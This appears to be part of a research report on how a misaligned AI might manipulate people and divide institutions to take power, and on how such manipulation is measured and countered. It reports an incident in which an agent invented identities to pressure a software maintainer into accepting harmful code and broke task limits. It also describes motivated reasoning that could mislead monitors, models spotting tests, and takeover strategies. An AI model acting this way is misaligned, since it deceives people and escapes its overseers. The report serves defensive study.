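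When groups changed every round and the two potential victims couldn't communicate, leaders exploited them in 92.5% of the later rounds. This fell to 75.3% when the two could privately tell each other whether they planned to resist. Keeping the same people together for 50 rounds without messages reduced it to 67.4%, and doing both reduced it to below 45%. The message from the person the leader had favoured mattered most. The two resisted together no more than 4% of the time when that person didn't promise to resist, compared with 48 to 70% of the time when both promised.

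The favoured players who resisted gave up money to protect someone else, and leaders often made them the next victims. When leaders couldn't see which player had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. The players were students who typically earned a few tens of dollars each, so we can't infer much about governments from the exact percentages. But the leaders in the experiment couldn't read the players' messages, whereas an AI that drafted and summarised its opponents' emails could read and alter them.

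The number of opponents who have to cooperate matters as much as how well they communicate. If ten governments all have to act to contain an AI, it needs to win over only one to stop them. If any six are enough, it needs to win over five. An AI that runs only on its developer's servers gains nothing by dividing foreign governments, since the developer can switch it off without their help. Dividing governments would help it much more once copies were running in many countries.

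### Conquerors with local allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo used three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that small forces have conquered much larger societies with only modest advantages in technology and cunning.

| Conqueror | His own force | Local help and divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule |
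| Francisco Pizarro, Peru | 168 | A civil war, and Inca generals who joined him |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 | Local rulers in conflict with one another |

Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that conquest is mostly diplomacy. He says people obey whoever they expect to win, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. He estimates that 98% of Cortés's army was native. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

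Cortés's allies had their own reasons for joining him. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that Mexico's peoples were already hostile to one another and looked for partners against the strongest of them. The city of Tlaxcala, his main ally, saw itself as using the Spanish to defeat the Aztecs, and it received better treatment than others after the conquest. A human faction that accepted an AI's help might likewise see itself as using the AI to defeat its rivals.

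Many readers objected that disease explains the American conquests better than diplomacy does. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés had seized the emperor and won his first allies, and that it killed people on both sides. Plague had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived, but it played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo suspects disease helped mainly by causing chaos the Spanish could exploit. If so, an AI's chances might also depend on waiting for a crisis.

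Another objection is that Kokotajlo picked lucky winners. He had only Cortés and Pizarro in mind when he guessed that the same period would have a similar story, and he found Afonso by looking for one. That is better than choosing three favourites from memory, but someone looking for a conqueror won't notice the people who failed. Kokotajlo later estimated that six to twelve other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end, and Afonso failed to capture Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea to rival traders.

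These cases are good evidence that a small outside force can conquer a divided society, but not of how often such a force succeeds. They also involved soldiers. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage, which an AI couldn't do without people or robots to hold him. People could also switch an AI off, an option the emperors didn't have against the Spaniards.

Kokotajlo imagines a different kind of war, in which people with AI advisers fight people without them. The side with AI wins, and by the end its advisers are giving the orders. An AI wouldn't need its own army at the start, but the winners would have to keep obeying it after the war, when they no longer needed its help against their enemies.

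### Divisions an AI could use today

AI companies already have a reason not to stop each other's dangerous projects. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that spread online in September, when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. People asked why companies were racing to build something so dangerous. A common answer is that a company that stops will lose its place to a rival that doesn't. As in the stag hunt, stopping works only if others stop too.

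Suppose a company suspects that its best model is misaligned. If it withdraws the model, its customers will go to a competitor whose model might be no safer. The company already has a competitive reason to keep the model, so the AI wouldn't have to bribe anyone. The AI could make the company more reluctant to act by exaggerating the competitor's lead.

Governments have similar reasons for distrust. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so a Chinese official might take an American warning about AI as an attempt to slow China down. According to press reports, an American plan to intercept a Chinese ship was based on a chatbot's mistake, which suggests that false information from an AI could also cause a confrontation. That was apparently an accident, and there is no documented case of an AI deliberately setting two governments against each other.

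AI systems may be divided too. Kokotajlo expects them to coordinate well even while competing, and points out that during his conquest Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. But if several AIs with different goals had to cooperate to take over, people could try to divide them by promising to reward whichever one exposed the others. For this to work, people would have to be able to keep the promise, and the AI would have to believe them.

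### People who would welcome a successor

Successionists believe AI could rightly take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. He sees them as descendants who will carry on what we began, and thinks we should give them every advantage and step aside when we have nothing left to contribute.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, thinks succession by AI is inevitable. He argues that nobody can decide for all humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. In his view, we can choose whether to see these successors as our offspring. The lack of unity in his first premise is also what makes divide-and-rule possible.

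Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of AI, would accept only a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer it to decide the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious, and he has called for international governance because a careless race to build AI could produce one that isn't. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people but would still accept the replacement of humanity as we know it.

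The researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that this disagreement would lead to war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he imagined "Cosmists", who feel a near-religious duty to build godlike machines, fighting "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. He thought billions could die. Neither side has formed an army so far, though people have argued the question in essays and at conferences.

Wanting a good successor is very different from backing a misaligned takeover. An AI that seized power to pursue a goal nobody valued would fail Faggella's test for a worthy successor. But it could pretend to pass, and people hoping for such a successor might be too ready to believe it. An engineer who shares Sutton's view that succession is inevitable has little reason to join a plot, but also less reason to report one.

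Such an engineer could matter a great deal. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises a podcast guest's argument that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may shape decisions affecting everyone. The guest was troubled that prominent people in the field can't agree that humans should stay in control. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes an essay by David A. Price that calls some of them "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline goes too far, because someone can accept that AI might replace us without hoping it will kill us.

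### Sympathy, hatred and ambition

People who think AI can suffer may want to help it for the same reason they would help an animal or a prisoner. In their view, deleting a conscious AI or forcing it to work could wrong it. A misaligned AI could ask them to copy it to a safe place, and they might see this as a rescue.

More people may come to hold this view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that AI researchers and members of the public both saw around a 70% chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2100. An older Public First poll found that only 30% of respondents would treat an AI equally even if it could feel as a human does, and 25% thought a human-level AI should have the right to refuse a task. If some AI systems can suffer, ignoring their pleas would be a poor defence against manipulation.

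A few people would like humanity to end. In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres examined "omnicidal agents", people who would kill everyone if they had the means. They include religious extremists who think destruction will bring a better world, people who want to end all suffering, radical environmentalists who see humans as a plague on nature, and people with private grudges. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the motives of wanting power over others and wanting to give AI a "fresh start" without human flaws.

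The taxonomy describes a future in which such wishes are more common, but gives little reason to think they are common now. Its historical example, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, asks people to stop having children and does not advocate killing anyone. In 2023 an anonymous user did tell an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, though the user may have meant it all as a joke.

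People who want everyone dead would also be awkward allies for most misaligned AIs. An AI might need human workers for years, and someone in a hurry to release a virus could ruin its plans. They would cooperate easily only if the AI also wanted everyone dead soon.

Money and ambition are much more ordinary motives. Paid helpers often don't know whom they are working for, but Aldrich Ames knew whom he was selling his colleagues to. Someone who knowingly helped an AI for money would have to think that the takeover would fail, or that they could enjoy the money afterwards.

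A person who wants to defeat a rival may be easier to recruit, because the AI can offer something they already want. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company won the Battle of Plassey after Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengali ruler's army, secretly agreed to change sides. Mir Jafar became ruler, and the company replaced him three years later. A politician could make the same mistake with an AI, knowing it had its own goals but confident of controlling it after the election. I think the desire to defeat a rival is the most dangerous of these motives, because it is common among people who already have power.

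### How common are these views?

Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people would help an AI that its developers were trying to shut down, but they have asked whether people would lawfully give AI power. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. The survey found that 35% would let an advanced AI control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. It also found that 21% strongly supported giving AI control of most policy and 49% opposed it.

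According to The Washington Times (2025), the poll question was about taking power away from most human lawmakers "if AI continues to improve". People could say yes because they disliked politicians, and nothing in the question suggested that the AI might have goals of its own. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that co-sponsored the poll, interpreted the result as a sign that young voters think the current system is failing them.

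Other surveys suggest much more caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted advanced AI to develop slowly and under heavy regulation. RadioLocman's *Poll* reports that only 15% of Americans would take a job with an AI as their direct supervisor, and 80% would not. People may be more willing to hand Congress over to an AI than to work under one, though the polls covered different age groups and aren't strictly comparable.

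There is no good estimate of how many people are successionists, or how many would help an AI out of sympathy, hatred or ambition. An ordinary poll couldn't measure the rarest of these groups. If 2% of respondents answered a yes-or-no question at random, about 1% of all respondents would say yes by accident. That is 100 times the one in 10,000 people assumed earlier to be willing to help a misaligned AI.

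## How is the power to manipulate measured?

To judge before release how well a particular model would exploit people's sympathy or ambition, which polls can't show, a company needs to know the model's capability, propensity and reach. Capability is how well the model manipulates people when it tries, propensity is how readily it tries, and reach is whom it can contact, for how long and with what tools.

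A very low value for any one of these factors can keep the danger small. An AI that is skilled at manipulation is harmless if it never tries it or can't contact anyone. But even rare attempts can add up in a widely used model. A test of 10,000 conversations could miss a rate of 3 attempts per 10,000, which would mean 30,000 attempts a day in a model with 100 million daily conversations. A misaligned AI might also manipulate only the few people who could help it, and a random sample of test participants would probably include none of them.

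### Opinions, actions and games

The usual test of capability, like the contest between AI and champion debaters, measures how far people's opinions shift compared with a control group's. The result depends on what the control group does. If its members chat with an AI about something else, the comparison shows the effect of the argument, whereas if they read a leaflet that makes the same case, the comparison shows how much more persuasive the AI is than the leaflet.

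Other tests measure actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. These are harder to fake than opinions, though the stakes are still low.

Hidden-information games measure deception more directly. Suppose an AI knows which of two boxes holds £10 and scores a point if the player opens the empty one. Players who ignored the AI would open the empty box half the time. If they open it 70% of the time, the AI's deception has raised that rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers know the right answer, so they don't have to argue about whether a claim was misleading. But bluffing is part of such a game, so it is weak evidence of how likely a model is to deceive people elsewhere.

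### Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both capability and propensity. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. They ran separate studies on public policy, personal finance and health in each country.

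Participants gave an initial view, such as how they would split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They then received one-sided information in one of three ways. About a third read a set of cards. Another third talked for at least five turns to a model that had a secret goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but had instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to a model with a secret goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

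The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. An AI judge checked for them in the policy conversations, the only ones on which the researchers had tested its accuracy. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without that instruction. If these replies were spread at random across conversations, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one tactic about 84% of the time with the instruction and 37% without it.

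Yet the model that manipulated more than three times as often was usually no more successful. The table shows which versions of the model clearly outperformed the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | Both versions | Both, especially the one told to manipulate | Version with only a goal did worse than the cards |
| Reversed a view | Both versions | Both versions | Only the version told to manipulate |
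| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | Both versions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | No clear difference | Both versions | No clear difference |

The AI therefore clearly changed what people did on only two of the six measures of action.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The results are correlations, so the model may have appealed to fear because a person was already resisting.

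Counting manipulative tactics takes little effort, but it can't replace measuring their effects. Akbulut and colleagues argue that the count still matters, because an attempt to bypass someone's judgement wrongs them even if it fails.

The study can't show how much of the change came from manipulation, because the model also used ordinary arguments. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and this made the AI look weaker by comparison. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health even though their existing views strengthened less. A company can't assume that a model that has little effect in one country or subject is equally harmless in another.

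The 8.8% figure is also a limited measure of propensity. The researchers gave Gemini a secret goal, so the figure measures how often it used these tactics to pursue an assigned goal, but not whether it would adopt such a goal itself.

### Replacing the people with AI

Studies of thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some evaluators have one model try to persuade another. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They found that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much more persuasive than earlier generations. They also trained models to resist persuasion, which cut the shift in opinion by up to 62% without reducing the models' general capabilities.

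These results aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's. A model that plays a person has no money to lose and no friends to consult, and it can't get bored and leave. Its sycophancy could also make a persuader seem more effective than it is. On the other hand, simulated people probably vary less than real ones, so tests on them could miss the rare person whom an AI would affect deeply.

Simulation can distort measures of propensity too. Akbulut and colleagues also generated artificial conversations, and Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in these than in conversations with real people. They think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones.

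In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar reason for preferring randomised trials with people. An automated test can spot a persuasive argument, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the setting. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the institute has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years.

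Tests between models are better suited to assessing whether an AI could win over another AI, such as one assigned to monitor it.

### A model that deceived without instructions

In July 2026 AISI obtained evidence on propensity by accident. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

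AISI concluded that the model used deception to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or told it not to. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke out of the task's limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

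Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 in which AISI tested Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five. The other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public offers to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused what it had left.

The incident is stronger evidence of propensity than of capability, since the attempt to manipulate the maintainer failed. It also shows how much reach matters, because the model couldn't have contacted the maintainer without internet access.

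One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation, starting just before the attack. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it attacked just as often, even with all 16. An explicit ban worked much better, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

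An evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 for its opinion would therefore have been falsely reassured. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often relied on poor evidence, such as signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools. In every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found, the model reached the conclusion that let it continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could mislead people or systems that monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

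### What a low score can mean

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not. In some of these attacks, deceiving people was only one part, so the rates measure willingness to break the limits of a task, not manipulation alone.

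| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
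| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often if attacks were easier.

Opus 5.5's score is harder to interpret. Anthropic's newer models objected to the attack itself, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore be better behaved or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake, so it might attack less often if it thought real people were involved.

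A low propensity score is therefore most reassuring for a model that can't tell tests from real use, but newer models seem to be getting better at telling them apart.

### How safety frameworks treat the risk

In 2025 the leading AI companies treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they respond. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracked and left it to its rules on model behaviour and use. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and that would be likely to cause severe harm as a result. DeepMind used early results from the study of 10,101 people in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic had published research on measuring persuasiveness in 2024,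 but its 2025 policy set no threshold for it.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, includes harmful manipulation among the main risks that developers should assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the EU's AI Act, defines such manipulation mainly by the harm it causes. The Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Such harm is difficult to test for because no ethical experiment can cause it, so companies have to infer the danger from what people do with a few dollars in an experiment.

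DeepMind's threshold concerns misuse, in which a person supplies the harmful intention, so an evaluator mainly needs to know the model's capability and reach. For a misaligned AI, the intention would have to come from the model, so its propensity to manipulate matters just as much, and propensity is the hardest of the three to measure. A threshold based on severe harm could also miss an AI that persuaded only one person, even if that person ran a data centre or a government.

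### Relationships, groups and voices

The trial of covert argument lasted only eight weeks, and the trial of emotional attachment only four. Neither tested an AI that spent months earning a person's trust and then asked for a dangerous favour. Such a test would be hard to run ethically because participants would form real attachments to the AI, even if the favour was staged.

These studies also pair one person with one AI. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this setup only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies. In a group, an AI could persuade two members and let them persuade the rest, which would make it more powerful than it appears in tests on individuals, unless the members compared what it had told them.

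Almost all the evidence comes from typed conversation. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask, in five languages and in both speech and text. But an AI can admit this and still manipulate someone, and RealityTest doesn't measure whether people are more likely to do what an AI asks when they can hear its voice or see a face.

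## What protects people and institutions?

Researchers have found defences that halve an AI's influence in a single conversation. Most tests of these defences used paid participants with little to lose and an AI that researchers had instructed to manipulate them. Institutions have older defences against human fraud and bad advice, but there is little direct evidence of how well these work against AI.

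### In the model

Companies can try to stop manipulation before a conversation begins. Costello and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Companies can also train a model to refuse. GPT-5.2 refused outright in about 16% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, and argued against the theory in another 63%. Both defences work better against misuse than against a misaligned model.

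Training against sycophancy addresses a problem that companies seem to create when they train models as assistants. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while all the versions later trained as assistants did so at least sometimes.

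*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling a model not to flatter people can backfire. It worked better to have the model consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. This cut sycophancy to nearly zero in six models, which still responded to real evidence.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal advice, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was sycophantic more often when users pushed back. To reduce this sycophancy, Anthropic made up relationship problems in which users pushed back, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them. It then tested the new model, Opus 4.7, on real conversations in which an older model had been sycophantic, presenting the older model's replies as Opus 4.7's own. On relationships,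 Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things also changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

Making models less flattering should reduce accidental delusional spirals. It would do less against an AI pursuing a goal, because that AI could behave well whenever it expected to be graded. A model that keeps its position when users disagree is also safer only if it is right, since the same firmness would help a misaligned adviser.

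### In the conversation

A second AI can watch the conversation and warn the user. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment fund, and decided how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. For some participants, a weaker model called a warden read every message and could send them private advice, but couldn't block anything.

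The manipulative assistant succeeded 30.4% of the time with a warden, compared with 65.4% without one. The warden helped least in the hiring task, where the improvement could be due to chance.

The warden also made people too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. At these rates, if only 100 of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. The two numbers would be equal only if about one conversation in five were manipulative. Some of the spoiled decisions did little harm, because users often offered the coding assistant a few files instead of a whole folder. Still, wardens seem better suited to decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as moving money or granting access, than to every chat.

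A warden AI can reduce manipulation even if it is less capable than the AI it watches. In simulations where AI models also played the users, manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. A user might therefore be able to run a small warden on their own computer. But the manipulators were told to pursue a goal and weren't told to evade a warden. A misaligned AI that expected one could spread its effort over months of harmless-looking messages, as romance scammers do. A warden built on the same model might also share the manipulator's goals and not warn the user.

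### Warnings and labels

A short warning before a conversation can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read that chatbots can have motives of their own and may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in their views by 48%, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally.

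Just telling people they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to protect them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot with different disclosures.

| What participants saw | Average shift in their views (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
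| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned nothing new from the label, because at least 98% of every group realised they were talking to an AI. Labels on written messages don't seem to help either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policy shifted people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference even though nearly everyone believed it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews some older experiments in which people rated an argument as less persuasive if it carried an AI label, though an argument can still change the views of people who rate it lower.

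A label could matter more when an AI's influence depends on passing as human, as in a romance scam, but an AI running such a scam would leave the label off.

A developer can't disclose an aim it doesn't know its AI has. Fortunately, Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as one that also told people which way the chatbot would argue. Nobody knows how long either warning would keep working. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that people would get used to disclosures, and people who see the same warning every day may eventually stop reading it.

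### Inoculation

Psychological inoculation, or prebunking, warns people about a manipulation technique and shows them a weak example with a rebuttal before they encounter the technique in real use. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about five techniques, such as scapegoating and false choices (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In online experiments, viewers became better at recognising all five. They then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and questioned 22,632 people, about half of whom had seen one in the previous day. The gain in recognition was at most about 5 percentage points.

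The results of a later test on Instagram look much better. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 60% of people who had watched at least half of a 19-second video spotted emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group. The gap was about as large five months later. But only about 1% of users answered the question, and the people who watched that much of the video may already have been more interested in the subject.

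People find it easier to recognise manipulation in a quiz than to notice it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people one of the same inoculation videos while they scrolled through a simulated feed. Viewers shared fewer manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts designed around the one technique the video covered. The effect disappeared when the researchers used real posts or mixed in posts that used other techniques. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) found no change in what people posted on Twitter, but probably only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw the video.

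The protection also fades. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) inoculated people against a misleading petition about climate science. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of an educational game was no longer detectable after nine days. Reminders can extend protection to three months or more, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association.

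Critics worry that inoculation makes people distrust everything. Someone who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones without being any better at telling them from true ones. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes two analyses that found this kind of general suspicion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) then combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 people and found that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford notes that these were the inoculation researchers' own experiments. The dispute matters for takeover because people who trusted nothing would also ignore a true warning about a dangerous AI.

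Inoculation may also prepare people for the wrong kind of persuasion. The videos teach viewers to spot emotional language and bad logic, whereas chatbots persuade best with large numbers of factual claims. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which describes a tool for flagging manipulation during AI chats, reports that almost all the evidence on inoculation comes from posts and articles. In a conversation, by contrast, helpful and manipulative replies can alternate, and the user has to respond to each as it arrives.

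### Helping someone who is already involved

Warnings come too late for a person who has spent months sending money to an invented partner or running errands for an invented employer. A bank could still delay an unusual payment and have trained staff phone the customer. Police could promise not to prosecute unwitting couriers who report their employer early. This promise might be especially useful against an AI with many recruits, because the AI needs all of them to keep quiet. Neither proposal seems to have been tested against an AI recruiter in a published trial.

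An outside opinion may also help, since it took a second chatbot to end Allan Brooks's delusion.

### In institutions

Identity checks make it harder for an AI to impersonate someone with authority. An officer who receives an order to stand down can call the commander on a number he already has. This would stop a forged order, but not a real order from a commander whom an AI had persuaded. Checks on strangers are weaker, because an AI can pay a real person to pass them.

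Requiring several people to approve a decision forces an AI to persuade them all. Suppose it has a 30% chance of misleading each official. If two officials investigate separately and both must approve, the chance of misleading both is 9%. With three, it is under 3%. If they all rely on one summary that the AI wrote, the chance could stay close to 30% however many there are. Institutions would therefore have to ensure that officials get their information from separate sources, as well as requiring each of them to approve.

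A delay could also help. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within a month, so a board that had to vote twice, a month apart, would be harder to sway with a single burst of persuasion. But an AI that the members consulted every day could renew the effect.

Leaders could also consult a rival AI, since a rival with opposite interests can sometimes expose the truth. This works less well if both AIs share a flaw. Suppose each of two AIs gives bad advice on 10% of questions, and a leader acts only when they agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If half of each AI's mistakes come from a shared flaw, both are wrong on about 5%. Adding a third AI with the same flaw would hardly reduce the leader's risk.

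Models from different companies may share flaws because they learned from similar text, similar human ratings or one another's output. Yao and colleagues found one such flaw in all five model families they tested. Most of the models trained as assistants gave up firmly held answers as readily as weakly held ones when a user proposed an alternative. If a president consulted three of these models and pressed each for the same plan, all three might give in. It would be safer to include human experts with their own access to the facts, and to ask all the advisers before revealing the president's preferred answer.

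### In law

The European Union has banned some AI manipulation, and it and several American states require chatbots to disclose what they are.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Regular reminders that the companion is an AI, and help for users at risk of suicide |
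| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Similar disclosures and safety rules, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to an AI |
| Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure and safety rules, plus limits on designs that keep people talking |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment left the ban on manipulation unchanged, according to ComplianceHub, and didn't delay the main transparency duties, according to the data protection consultancy DPO Centre. ComplianceHub says generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-made. The amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

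By mid-2026 about a dozen American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes Oregon's and Washington's laws as a new generation because they cover how a chatbot's design keeps people engaged. Regulating that design gets closer to the causes of attachment than reminding users that they are talking to a machine, which Brooks knew all along.

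There seem to be no publicly known fines yet under the EU's manipulation ban or the state AI companion laws. Companies that break Article 50 of the EU AI Act face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. New York can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Users in Oregon and Washington will be able to sue companies themselves, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on older consumer protection laws.

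These laws all bind companies and can't deter an AI directly, but they could give companies a financial reason to look for manipulation in their own models. However, Article 50 requires the kind of disclosure that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The two researchers suggest borrowing from the EU's political advertising rules, which make advertisers name their sponsors, by requiring chatbots to disclose what they are trying to achieve.

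### Where the gaps are

Every route to power has at least one defence supported by some evidence, but the evidence is much better for defences in ordinary conversations than in recruitment or advice to leaders.

| Route | Tested so far | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mass opinion | Warnings before a single conversation | Warnings that still work after months of use |
| Devoted followings | Training that seems to reduce flattery | Ways to loosen an attachment that has already formed |
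| Hired operatives | Filters for suspicious job advertisements, and wardens when an AI asks for file access | Payment delays and amnesties for recruits |
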